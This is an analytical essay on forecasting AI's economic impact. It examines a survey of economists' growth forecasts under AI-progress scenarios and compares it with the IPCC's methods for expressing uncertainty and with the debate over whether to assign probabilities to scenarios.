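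According to the summary Karger and colleagues published alongside the paper, economists explained their forecasts by pointing to the decades that passed before electricity and personal computers raised productivity. They also expected ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to hold growth back. Most of those obstacles would exist in every scenario, which brings the medians closer together.

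Learning which scenario will occur doesn't always reduce uncertainty. The standard deviation of the growth forecast falls from 1.49 to 1.36 percentage points if AI progress turns out slow or moderate, but rises to 1.98 if progress is rapid. The economists know roughly how a familiar economy behaves, but are much less sure about one in which AI outperforms people at most tasks.

### How firm the 5% is

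Because the slow and moderate scenarios are merged, the calculation counts the difference between them as within-scenario variance. With three separate scenarios, the medians and weights above give a between-scenario variance of 0.19 instead of 0.11, which raises its share of total variance from 5.1% to about 8.5%.

The subtraction also gave a negative variance for some people. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, expects growth in that scenario to be 3 points above their overall mean, and has an overall standard deviation of 1 point. The rapid scenario then contributes at least 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 to the variance, but the total is only 1, so the rest would have to be negative. Karger and colleagues dropped such answers. They write that 11–21% of economists' distributions had this problem, depending on the question, but their table shows 5.7–15.6%, including 7.0% for GDP growth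 to 2030. Among the general public, the share for that question was 38%.

Dropping these answers probably lowers the between-scenario share, because a forecast fails the test when it depends heavily on the scenario. The effect on economists' share for 2030 growth should be small, since few of their answers were dropped, but the public's figures are less reliable.

Anchoring could matter more. The survey page showed a chart of past growth next to each question, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to it. Respondents also saw results from an earlier expert panel, which had expected 29.8% of experts to choose slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. The economists gave the moderate scenario almost the same average weight, 47.4%, but they gave slow about eight points more than the panel had and rapid about eight points less.

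If the charts pulled the rapid forecast towards the historical rate, the between-scenario variance shrank with the square of the gap between forecasts. If the economists had expected 5% growth under rapid progress, with everything else unchanged, the between-scenario share would be nearly 30%. A 5% forecast is plausible, since it was the median answer of 51 computer scientists who took a shortened version of the survey in February 2026.

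All three problems make the published 5% too low. Even at 30%, though, most of the variance would still lie within scenarios.

The 5% is also a limited guide to uncertainty about AI because it concerns total GDP growth. Growth to 2030 depends on recessions, wars, immigration and interest rates, and uncertainty about all of these falls within the scenarios. The OECD's figure of 0.4–1.3 percentage points is an estimate of AI's contribution alone. The scenarios could account for a much larger share of the uncertainty about that contribution than of the uncertainty about total growth, but the survey didn't ask about AI's contribution separately.

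Variance is also a poor guide to extremes. Suppose growth follows a bell curve in both the rapid and the merged scenario, with the means and standard deviations above. The chance of growth over 6% a year is then about 9% under rapid progress and about 0.3% otherwise. Although the rapid scenario has a weight of only 14%, it accounts for roughly four-fifths of the total chance of such growth. The scenarios therefore matter more to a central bank preparing for unprecedented economic conditions than to an investor who cares about average returns, who can mostly ignore them. An unlikely scenario can account for an even larger share of the risk of a rare catastrophe.

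### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

Economist Tom Cunningham argues in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) that forecasters differ mainly over how capable AI will become. The paper draws on fourteen published forecasts, whose estimates of AI's addition to annual growth range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Karger and colleagues quote its conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," but reach the opposite one. In their data, disagreement about the odds of the scenarios accounts for 0.3% of the variance in growth forecasts, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1%.

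Published models give Cunningham's view some support. Acemoglu's low estimate assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. A 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which growth reaches 18% a year, assumes that machines can do all human work within twenty years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares the same two forecasts and traces the gap to three questions, the first of which is what kinds of work AI can do. Changing only that assumption would remove a good part of the difference.

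Other entries in Cunningham's collection, by contrast, differ over economics even when the share of tasks AI automates is held fixed. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, projects that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. Acemoglu's method, scaled up in proportion from 4.6% to 30% of tasks, would give a productivity gain of under 5% over a decade. Annual growth would therefore differ between the two models by a factor of about forty. Acemoglu's formula is meant only for small changes, while GATE assumes that society invests enormous sums in more computing power as AI pays off.

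GATE's output is also a conditional forecast that is easy to mistake for a prediction. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years.

The survey evidence is weaker than a ratio of 16.1 to 0.3 suggests. Most of the economists' disagreement about AI's progress is over whether it will be slow or moderate. The middle half of them put the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%. The calculation merges those two scenarios, so it counts this disagreement as one about economics. A rough correction, using the spread of these probabilities and the three medians, raises disagreement about capability to about 2% of the variance and lowers disagreement about effects to about 14%.

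The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one economist might imagine AI that only just meets the description and another something far beyond it. Karger and colleagues accept that this could make a disagreement about AI look like a disagreement about growth. They think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the scenario text mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Disagreement about growth within the rapid scenario makes up 5.6% of the total variance. If all of it came from economists imagining different AI, disagreement about AI and disagreement about growth would be roughly equal, at about 8% each, which would partly support Cunningham's argument.

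A different test avoids the merged scenarios. Karger and colleagues split the economists by how likely they thought rapid progress was. Those above the median expected labour force participation of 60.0% in 2050, and those below it expected 58.0%. That gap is small and in the opposite direction to what AI-driven job losses would imply. They also split the economists by the growth they expected if progress was rapid. About a quarter expected at least 5% a year, and they put participation in 2050 at 53.3%, against 60.0% for the rest. The economists' forecasts therefore differed much more with their beliefs about AI's effects than with their beliefs about its progress. The group expecting at least 5% growth has only 15 people, so the size of the second gap is uncertain.

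Cunningham has since taken a stronger view of the most capable systems, expecting in the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* (2026) that "things would go bananas" if computers could do everything that people can. The survey's rapid scenario falls somewhat short of that, since AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all, yet the median economist forecast 3.3% growth under it. Even full agreement about AI's abilities would probably not reconcile these two views.

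### Later forecasts and progress in 2026

The main survey is a weak basis for scenario weights because only three per cent of experts answered, once each, over a winter in which AI changed quickly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, answered a shorter version of the same questions between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Its 54 economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20% and slow progress 25%, compared with 10% and 40% in the main survey. The two surveys had different respondents as well as different dates, so Karger and colleagues can't say how much of the difference was a response to events.

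Both groups of economists gave an unconditional median growth forecast of 2.5% a year to 2030, but the range widened between the main survey and the panel. The median 10th percentile fell from 1.0% to 0.6%, and the median 90th percentile rose from 4.0% to 5.0%.

In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs by the end of 2030. METR's finding of 12 hours by February 2026 means that AI had already passed that mark before the survey closed, at least on METR's tasks. Those tasks are better defined than freelance jobs, where the client may keep changing the brief, and the survey also requires AI to be cheap and reliable. The scenario also covers robots and self-driving cars, so a panel in 2030 could still choose it as the best overall match.

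Even so, the 38.6% weight on slow progress now looks too high. Moving all of it to the other two scenarios, in proportion to their weights, would raise the economists' growth forecast only from about 2.5% to 2.8%, again because the three medians are close together.

Karger and colleagues collected nine other projections of US growth for the same years, from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the Congressional Budget Office. Eight of the nine lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, which is what the surveyed economists expect if AI progress is slow. By the economists' estimates, a budget office that uses such a baseline is implicitly planning for slow AI progress.

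Later surveys asked the panel about more than growth. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, members returned for the first time to a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, and they also forecast near-term progress on METR's measure. The METR question is more useful for testing forecasters because the answer will be known within months. Another survey, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes and cybercrime, often under specific scenarios of AI progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a possible ten-year increase in life expectancy if AI progress is rapid. Most of the panel considered rapid progress unlikely when they last assigned probabilities to the scenarios in these surveys.

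### The same division in climate projections

Climate scientists have divided uncertainty in this way for longer. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (2009), Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton of the University of Reading took temperature projections from 15 climate models under three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. They fitted a smooth curve to each simulation and measured three kinds of spread:

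- *Internal variability* is the natural fluctuation of the climate around the curves.
- *Model uncertainty* is the difference between models given the same emissions.
- *Scenario uncertainty* is the difference between the average results for the three emissions scenarios.

Hawkins and Sutton found that the choice of scenario adds little to the uncertainty in global temperature over the next few decades, and that differences between models add more. By the end of the century, the choice of scenario is the largest source of uncertainty. Warming depends on accumulated emissions, so two emissions paths that look alike in 2030 can lead to very different temperatures in 2090.

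Hawkins and Sutton gave the three emissions scenarios equal weight because the scenarios came without probabilities. Their scenario share therefore depends on which scenarios modellers happened to run, and adding a more extreme one would have raised it. Equal weights would raise the chance of rapid AI progress from the economists' 14% to 33%, but would lift the between-scenario share for their growth forecasts only from 8.5% to about 10%, because the medians are so close. Growth figures in published models vary much more, so the choice of weights there would largely determine the between-scenario share.

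Climate scientists also get a smaller within-scenario part because their measure covers differences between models but misses any error that all the models share. The economists' intervals include whatever each economist could think of, from a financial crisis to a war.

Differences between scenarios account for only about 5% of the economists' uncertainty, even for growth in 2045–2049, whereas climate scenarios account for a larger share as time passes. Part of the reason is that the survey asked about the growth *rate*, which is more like yearly emissions than temperature. The size of the economy accumulates as warming does. Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid progress would make US GDP $54.7 trillion in 2050, against $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast, a 25% difference even though the growth rates are never much more than a percentage point apart. But uncertainty within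 each scenario also accumulates, at a rate that depends on whether a bad five years tends to be followed by a good five years or another bad one. The survey didn't ask about that, so we can't tell from it whether the scenarios would account for more of the uncertainty about the size of the economy in 2050 than about its growth.

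## The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales

Climate scientists have also spent longer than AI forecasters working out how to communicate uncertainty. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own, and since 2000 it has had written rules for rating the certainty of each finding. The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules, which the IPCC used for that report (AR5, 2013–14) and the sixth (AR6, 2021–23).

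The IPCC uses two scales. *Confidence* rates qualitatively how well evidence and expert agreement support a finding, and *likelihood* expresses probability with a word tied to a numerical range. AI forecasters could use both, but IPCC authors have struggled to distinguish them, and some of the rules work only inside an organisation like the IPCC.

### From evidence to confidence

An IPCC author team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It also rates agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion.

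The team can then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should increase with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, and teams may give different levels to the same combination. If evidence is limited and agreement low, the team reports only those two ratings. It should use "low" and "very low" confidence only for matters of major concern, and explain why it is reporting such a finding.

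In *Summary for Policymakers*, from AR6's volume on physical science, Allan, Arias and colleagues have high confidence that the annual average area of Arctic sea ice in 2011–2020 was the lowest since at least 1850. They have only medium confidence that the late-summer area was the smallest in at least 1,000 years, a period that began long before systematic measurement. They give no confidence level for whether humans caused the Antarctic ice sheet to lose mass, reporting only "limited evidence, with medium agreement". Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact, without a rating, when the evidence is overwhelming, and AR6 calls it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

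Confidence is not a probability. A farmer with sixty years of rainfall records could have very high confidence that the chance of a dry year is 30%.

For every key finding, authors must also write a *traceable account*, a description in the chapter of the evidence and judgement behind the rating. It can cover the standards of evidence they applied, how they reconciled conflicting lines of research and which assumptions the finding depends on. Section numbers after each statement in the AR6 summary point to the relevant parts of the chapters, so readers can trace the statement back to the studies.

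Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion begins.

### The seven likelihood terms

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
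| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (over 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so 65% can still count as likely. The ranges also overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is likely, very likely and extremely likely, and an author who writes "likely" has ruled out very little. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full probability distribution, or a narrower range such as 90–95%, whenever the evidence allows one. Psychologists have tested whether readers take the words to mean these percentages.

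"About as likely as not" should not be used to express ignorance. A farmer can use it for a dry year if half the years on record were dry. A newcomer with no records, who says 50% only because a year must be either dry or not, should report limited evidence instead. A reader who saw "about as likely as not" would assume that somebody had grounds for ruling out both 10% and 90%.

### Choosing how precise to be

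Six criteria, lettered A to F, match the rating to what authors know about a quantity.

| | What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Little about the processes, or not even the direction of change | Evidence and agreement only |
| B | The direction but not the size | Confidence, if possible |
| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, and confidence in any assumption that matters a lot |
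| D | A range | The probability of the range, if possible; otherwise confidence |
| E | The probability of an event or range | A likelihood term or probability |
| F | A whole probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, including the tails |

Criteria E and F apply only when the authors' confidence is high or very high. They then don't have to state it, so a likelihood term given without a confidence level in an IPCC report implies at least high confidence.

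The OECD's range for AI's contribution to productivity growth would fall under criterion D. Because the range has no probability, the OECD economists would need to give a confidence rating and explain what determines the two ends. Karger and colleagues collected percentiles for growth under rapid AI progress, as criterion F requires, but few people would claim high confidence in those percentiles.

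### Warming under two emissions scenarios

AR6 projects how much warmer the world will be in 2081–2100 than in 1850–1900 under each of five emissions scenarios. In SSP2-4.5, carbon dioxide emissions stay around current levels until mid-century, and the best estimate of warming is 2.7°C, with a very likely range of 2.1–3.5°C. In SSP5-8.5, emissions roughly double by 2050, and the best estimate is 4.4°C, with a very likely range of 3.3–5.7°C.

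Each range is a probability interval for warming if emissions follow a given scenario. Allan and colleagues do not assess how likely the scenario itself is, a choice that climate researchers dispute. They rate warming above 2°C this century as extremely likely under SSP2-4.5 and extremely unlikely under SSP1-1.9, the scenario with the lowest emissions.

Readers sometimes merge the scenarios' ranges into one. The blog Exploring the Problem Space notes that the IPCC doesn't assess the likelihood of the scenarios, but then takes the lowest and highest ends of the five ranges and reports that warming is "very likely" to be between 1.0°C and 5.7°C.

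Combining the very likely ranges of two scenarios can give a span too wide to be a 90% interval. The ranges for SSP2-4.5 and SSP5-8.5 together span 2.1–5.7°C. Suppose each range leaves out 5% of outcomes at each end. If SSP2-4.5 occurs, about 5% of outcomes fall below the span, and if SSP5-8.5 occurs, about 5% fall above it. The span therefore contains about 95% of outcomes whatever the scenario weights are.

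The probabilities within the span depend almost entirely on the weights given to the two scenarios. The chance of more than 4.4°C is half the weight of SSP5-8.5, so it is 25% if the scenarios are equally likely and 5% if SSP5-8.5 has a weight of 10%. If outcomes roughly follow a bell curve on each side of the median, the 90% interval for the mixture runs from 2.2°C to 5.4°C with equal weights. Reducing the weight of SSP5-8.5 to 10% changes the interval to 2.1°C to 4.4°C, with no change to the climate models.

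The blog's sentence is narrowly true. If emissions follow one of the five scenarios, the chance of warming between 1.0°C and 5.7°C is at least 95%, and "very likely" covers anything above 90%. But a reader would reasonably infer that warming has about a 5% chance of exceeding 5.7°C, when the chance is about 5% multiplied by the probability assigned to the highest scenario. That is 1% if the scenario's probability is 20%, and 0.1% if it is 2%.

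A rule in the 2010 note would help here. When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to rate the cause and the effect separately, since an effect can be nearly certain to follow from a doubtful cause. They recommend this especially for effects with severe consequences. In AR6, the IPCC follows half of the rule for emissions, rating the warming under a scenario but not the likelihood of the scenario. An assessor who followed the whole rule for the stolen AI model would rate the chance of theft separately from the chance of an attack if a theft occurred. The assessor would also describe the evidence for each, which may be good for thefts and poor for what thieves would do.

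### Changes to the rules since 2000

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance for the Third Assessment Report, with a numerical scale for confidence and words for evidence and agreement. For the fourth report, a 2005 note offered several approaches, and the working groups chose different ones. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, Working Group I, on physical science, mostly used likelihood. Working Group II, on impacts and adaptation, used both likelihood and confidence, and Working Group III, on cutting emissions, used evidence and agreement. Confidence levels in the fourth report were still defined numerically, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct.

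In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that authors explain how they reached their ratings and stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The note published that November removed the numbers from confidence, kept them for likelihood, and made evidence and agreement the basis of every key finding in all three working groups. This stopped authors from giving vague statements an 8 in 10 chance of being right, but it left "high confidence" without a fixed meaning that could be checked against outcomes.

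For AR6, the IPCC kept the 2010 note and turned it into a step-by-step diagram. AR6 also has a category of "low-likelihood, high impact" outcomes, defined as those whose probability is "low or not well known". Including outcomes whose probability is "not well known" is hard to reconcile with the 2010 rules. Such outcomes may be quite likely, which the label "low-likelihood" obscures.

No new guidance note has appeared for the seventh report. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written by a committee for a February workshop on assessment methods, still cites the 2010 note. It suggests supplementary guidance for particular kinds of evidence, drawing on GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate evidence on points such as risk of bias, imprecision and unpublished results. The IPCC has not endorsed this material. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy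 evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, offer such guidance for studies of what climate policies have achieved. They say that confidence ratings often rest on expert judgement instead of a repeatable process, and propose basing them on systematic reviews.

Any such change would come late for the physical scientists, who have already written a first draft of their report. *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3* (Davies, 2026) describes their November meeting in Arusha, Tanzania, after outside experts had reviewed that draft. The report's first chapter will cover ways of combining lines of evidence, according to the IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* (2026).

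### Criticisms of the two scales

The most persistent criticism is that nobody has settled how confidence and likelihood are related. For example, AR5 uses both scales for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It rates a value between 1.5°C and 4.5°C as likely, with high confidence, and a value above 6°C as very unlikely, with medium confidence.

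Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill pointed out in 2018 that these statements conflict if confidence belongs to the outcome. If at least 66% of the probability lies between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, no more than about a third is left for all other values. So, with high confidence, a value above 6°C is at most "unlikely". Yet the IPCC had only medium confidence in its statement about values above 6°C, which gives readers two answers about how solid the evidence on extreme warming is.

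AR6 gives the very likely range of equilibrium climate sensitivity as 2–5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper. An earlier version of its first chapter gave the range without confidence ratings, and the IPCC replaced it with the summary's wording. Under the 2010 guidance note, a probability needs high confidence, so the upper end should not have had one. Breaking the rule was reasonable, because planners need to know that the upper limit is less well supported than the lower one, and the note has no other way to express this.

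IPCC authors also apply the scales unevenly. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020), a study of the IPCC's special reports, notes that the framework had not changed since 2010 despite criticism of inconsistent use in AR5. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, published the day Working Group II released its part of AR5, questioned the summary's reliance on confidence terms, which have no numbers attached. Some of this unevenness is reasonable, because physicists can run a climate model hundreds of times and count the results, but nobody can do that for how a city will adapt to floods. Still, it makes findings hard to compare, because "high confidence" from one group and "likely" from another are not on a common scale.

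Other critics think the wording is too cautious. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) counted the ratings in AR5's volume on physical science and found that the average confidence was medium and the average likelihood was "likely" or "unlikely". They call this "remarkably conservative" and attribute it to the IPCC's recommendations, the complexity of the research and the politically motivated debates around it. The count is weak evidence of understatement, because IPCC authors may state their most secure findings as facts without a rating, which excludes them from the average. A fair test would compare the ratings with later outcomes.

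A better example of caution is AR5's temperature projections. AR5 took the range that covered 90% of climate model results and called it "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%, to allow for errors the models might share. This was sensible, but it mixed doubts about the quality of the evidence into the likelihood term, so readers can't tell from "likely" alone whether the models disagreed or the authors distrusted them.

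### Pairing probability ranges with confidence levels

Helgeson, Bradley and Hill proposed attaching confidence to the probability statement instead of the outcome. Confidence then trades off against precision. Without new research, authors can be more confident in a probability of 0–33% than in one of 0–10%, because the wider range includes the narrower one.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a reply to their proposal, goes through their example. They sort several probability distributions for climate sensitivity by plausibility. The two most plausible form an inner set, which represents medium confidence. Adding three less plausible ones makes an outer set of five, which represents high confidence. Because the outer set always includes the inner one, the probability range can only widen as confidence rises.

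To rate the claim that climate sensitivity exceeds 6°C, the authors look up the probability that each distribution gives it. The two distributions in the inner set give almost zero and just under 10%, so the medium-confidence range is 0–10%, or "very unlikely". If the three other distributions give 4%, 15% and 30%, the high-confidence range is 0–30%, or "unlikely". This resolves the apparent contradiction in AR5, because the medium-confidence rating uses only the inner set and the high-confidence rating uses all five distributions.

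Decision-makers can also use the confidence levels to choose which likelihood range to act on. In a decision model that Hill had developed earlier, people demand more confidence when more is at stake. For example, a council might be considering a flood barrier that is worth building only if the chance of extreme warming exceeds 20%. If the barrier is small and engineers can raise it later, the council might accept the medium-confidence range of 0–10% and not build. If the barrier would protect a million people, the council would use the high-confidence range of 0–30%, and it could not dismiss the project because that range includes chances above 20%.

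*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not apply this coherently. The objection depends on which of three things the distributions represent.

- **Chances in nature.** The authors don't know which distribution is correct, and confidence is the probability that the correct one is in the set. This is coherent, but it doesn't fit climate sensitivity, which is uncertain because knowledge is incomplete and not because nature rolls dice.
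- **The authors' own beliefs, given all the evidence.** This fits better, but the authors would need a collection of such distributions for each quantity, and they rarely have even one. A 2020 study led by Steven Sherwood was among the first to combine the main lines of evidence on climate sensitivity into a single distribution, and few other quantities are as well studied. Nor is there an accepted way to rank distributions that all fit the evidence.
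- **The distributions in published studies.** The authors do have these, but each study uses only part of the evidence, such as temperature records or ancient climates. No one who knew all the evidence would hold any of them as a belief, so the lowest and highest probabilities among them would be arbitrary numbers.

The practical objection is convincing for most of what the IPCC assesses, but the objection to ranking is less convincing. AR6 already treated some probabilities as better supported than others when it gave the two ends of one range different levels of confidence. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill ask the IPCC to make that judgement explicit and check that it is consistent. But without a shared standard, two teams might draw the line between medium and high confidence in different places, and the three accept that the IPCC would need one. The reply offers no replacement, but mentions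 a 2017 proposal by Katharine Mach and colleagues that would eliminate the confidence scale.

The objection about partial evidence matters less for AI forecasts based on surveys. Each forecaster who answers a survey like that of Karger and colleagues gives one distribution based on everything they know, so these surveys already provide the collection of distributions that the IPCC lacks. The forecasts still have to be ranked. Putting those nearest the median in the inner set would measure only agreement, and the outliers may be right. Ranking forecasters by their calibration on past questions would be better, but few past questions concern economies transformed by AI.

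### What depends on the IPCC's institutions

The confidence scale gets much of its meaning from how the IPCC produces a report, which takes three to four years. According to the IPCC's workshop paper, governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, who meet four times for a week each. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. Delegates from its 195 member governments then approve the summary line by line. "Medium confidence" in that summary is therefore a collective judgement that many informed people have had the chance to challenge, whereas the same words from a single forecaster or company are an opinion about the quality of their own work.

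The agreement rating also needs a large literature. Researchers now publish about as many climate studies each year as the IPCC assessed in its first four reports combined. Cunningham's comparison of forecasts of AI and growth drew on only fourteen forecasts. Several of these share a method or a data source, so their agreement may mean only that the forecasters borrowed from one another.

Government approval makes it hard for a minister to disown the findings later, but it is slow and sometimes stalls. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported on 4 December that countries had agreed next year's budget but put off deciding when the seventh assessment report would come out, after six meetings in a row had failed to settle both. Physical climate science can tolerate such delays, but AI is changing so fast that an assessment that took four years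 would be out of date before delegates began reviewing it.

A team of two can follow other parts of the note without an institution. It can print the percentage next to the likelihood term, rate a scenario separately from its consequences, write down estimates before discussing them, and avoid using 50% to mean "we don't know". It can also write a traceable account, but this would be as valuable only if someone outside the team read it critically.

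The IPCC has good reason to reserve probabilities for findings that deserve high confidence. Governments take its confidence ratings seriously even without a probability, and its critics would seize on a bad number. If AI forecasters adopted this rule, they would publish almost no probabilities, least of all for the catastrophes that regulators ask about. They would do better to give a probability and rate the evidence behind it as weak. AR6 did a milder version of this for the upper end of climate sensitivity.

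## Whether scenarios should be given probabilities

The IPCC estimates how likely a given amount of warming is under an emissions scenario, but seldom how likely the scenario itself is. This practice dates to 2000, when it published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions for the twenty-first century without assigning them probabilities, and denied that any was a "central" or "best-guess" future. Climate researchers have argued about that decision ever since. Most makers of AI scenarios also leave out probabilities, so the same arguments apply to them.

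### The argument for weights

Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climate scientist who had helped write the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty, objected in 2001. He set out his reasoning at more length in *Climate Change* (2006). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Risk is probability times consequence, so a politician who has to rank global warming against housing, security and health research needs both.
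2. If experts give no odds, politicians won't do without them. They will guess what they think the experts think.
3. Experts' odds are subjective too, but experts know more.
4. Experts should therefore publish odds, even odds in which they have low confidence.

To support the first step, Schneider asked colleagues why they weren't all working to stop the next 10-kilometre asteroid. Such an impact would be far worse than climate change, but the odds are about one in 100 million a year. Even if it killed all 8 billion people, the average toll would be 80 deaths a year. Ranking dangers by their consequences alone would put the asteroid first.

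The third step is less secure. In its summary of the dispute, the IPCC (2007) noted that experts, unlike politicians, have established techniques for controlling well-known biases in such judgements. Schneider's own evidence was informal. At an IPCC meeting in Marrakech, most of the scenario authors had defended a statement that their six illustrative scenarios were "equally sound". He thought it ridiculous to treat an egalitarian world of sharing as just as likely as a rich, unequal one that runs on fossil fuels, so he began asking his audiences which they thought more probable. Of the thousands of people who raised a hand, no more than half a dozen chose the egalitarian world. But the fossil-fuel scenario leads to about 4.6°C of warming by 2100, and the world is now heading for 2.5–3°C. The vote is evidence that people have opinions about which scenarios are more likely, but not that those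 opinions are accurate.

Schneider also accepted that a single scenario, as one exact path, has zero probability. Probabilities would therefore have to be assigned to groups of similar scenarios, as Karger and colleagues later did for AI progress in their survey.

Wigley and Raper's 2001 paper, *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, showed that giving scenarios probabilities can make a projected range more informative. The IPCC had just projected warming of 1.4–5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, without saying how likely any part of the range was. Wigley and Raper treated 35 of the emissions scenarios as equally likely and combined each with 25 values for climate sensitivity and five values for each of three other uncertain quantities, in 109,375 runs of a simple climate model. The resulting 90% interval was 1.7–4.9°C. The chance of exceeding 5.8°C was only 0.6%, because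 that takes both very high emissions and a very sensitive climate.

Wigley and Raper's weights are hard to defend. They gave the scenarios equal odds because the IPCC had declined to rank them, but the IPCC had not found them equally likely. As in Hawkins and Sutton's study, which also used equal weights, the result depends on which scenarios the modellers happened to write. Wigley and Raper said that the assumption of equal odds needed more work, and suspected that the highest scenarios overstated warming because governments would act against ozone pollution.

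Their interval of 1.7–4.9°C is also a conditional forecast, because the scenarios assumed that no government would adopt a policy to limit climate change. The weights covered population, economic growth and technology, but not climate policy.

### The argument against weights

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the authors of the 2000 scenarios, answered Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was likeliest. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, made the fuller case, which also has four steps:

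1. Future emissions depend on what people decide, and the twenty-first century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth. Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide.
2. The people involved can't agree on the right model, on the probabilities to feed into it, or on the values by which to rank the results.
3. Decision-makers treat a published probability as a fact about the world and prepare too narrowly, or else they believe only the probabilities that suit their politics.
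4. They can make good decisions without agreed probabilities.

The warning in the third step is fair, but it also applies to scenarios without probabilities, because a lobbyist who would reject a probability they dislike could just as easily pick whichever scenario suits them.

Analysts usually estimate probabilities first and then look for the policy with the best average result. Lempert and colleagues start with a policy instead. They test it against thousands of combinations of assumptions, identify the ones in which it does badly, and look for cheap ways to protect against those. Only then do they ask how likely the bad cases would have to be for another policy to be the better choice.

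A wheat farmer can work out by hand how likely a dry year must be to justify planting a hardier seed. Ordinary seed yields 8 tonnes a hectare in a wet year and 4 in a dry one. Suppose the hardier seed yields 7.8 and 5.5. It yields 1.5 tonnes more than ordinary seed in a dry year and 0.2 less in a wet one, so it is better on average if the chance of a dry year is above 0.2 ÷ 1.7, or about 12%. Estimates of that chance from rival climate models range from 10% to 70%. The farmer can't say which model is right, but the hardier seed is better across nearly all of that range.

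The method removes the need for an exact probability, but Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove probabilities altogether. The farmer still has to judge whether the chance is above 12%. Analysts also have to choose which models, assumptions and policies to include, and a danger that nobody thought of won't appear among the bad cases. The method works best when there is a precaution with only a small downside. If the hardier seed yielded a tonne less in wet years, the break-even chance would be 40%, in the middle of the disputed range, and the farmer would need to know which model to believe.

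RAND, where Lempert worked, now applies similar thinking to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to debate exact probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its likelihood, and Sarma and colleagues want AI planners to do the same for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and require preparation. Language models did most of the paper's drafting, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.

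Sarma and colleagues have good reasons for distrusting exact figures. AGI is a one-time event that hasn't happened, so nobody can check a forecaster's record on it. They also rate published timelines and forecasts of economic impact as weak signals, and trends in computing power and investment as strong ones. But their three criteria don't tell a ministry how to divide its money. An asteroid strike would be consequential and nobody is ready for one, and it stays near the bottom of the list only because it is unlikely. The timing of AGI raises the same problem. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives within one to four years, many of the preparations they recommend would come too late. How much a government should spend on quick, crude measures instead of slow, thorough ones depends on how likely such an early arrival is.

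Part of their advice amounts to adjusting the scenarios' weights without writing them down. They want governments to set triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They write that either event should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind the slower scenarios.

### States of the world and choices

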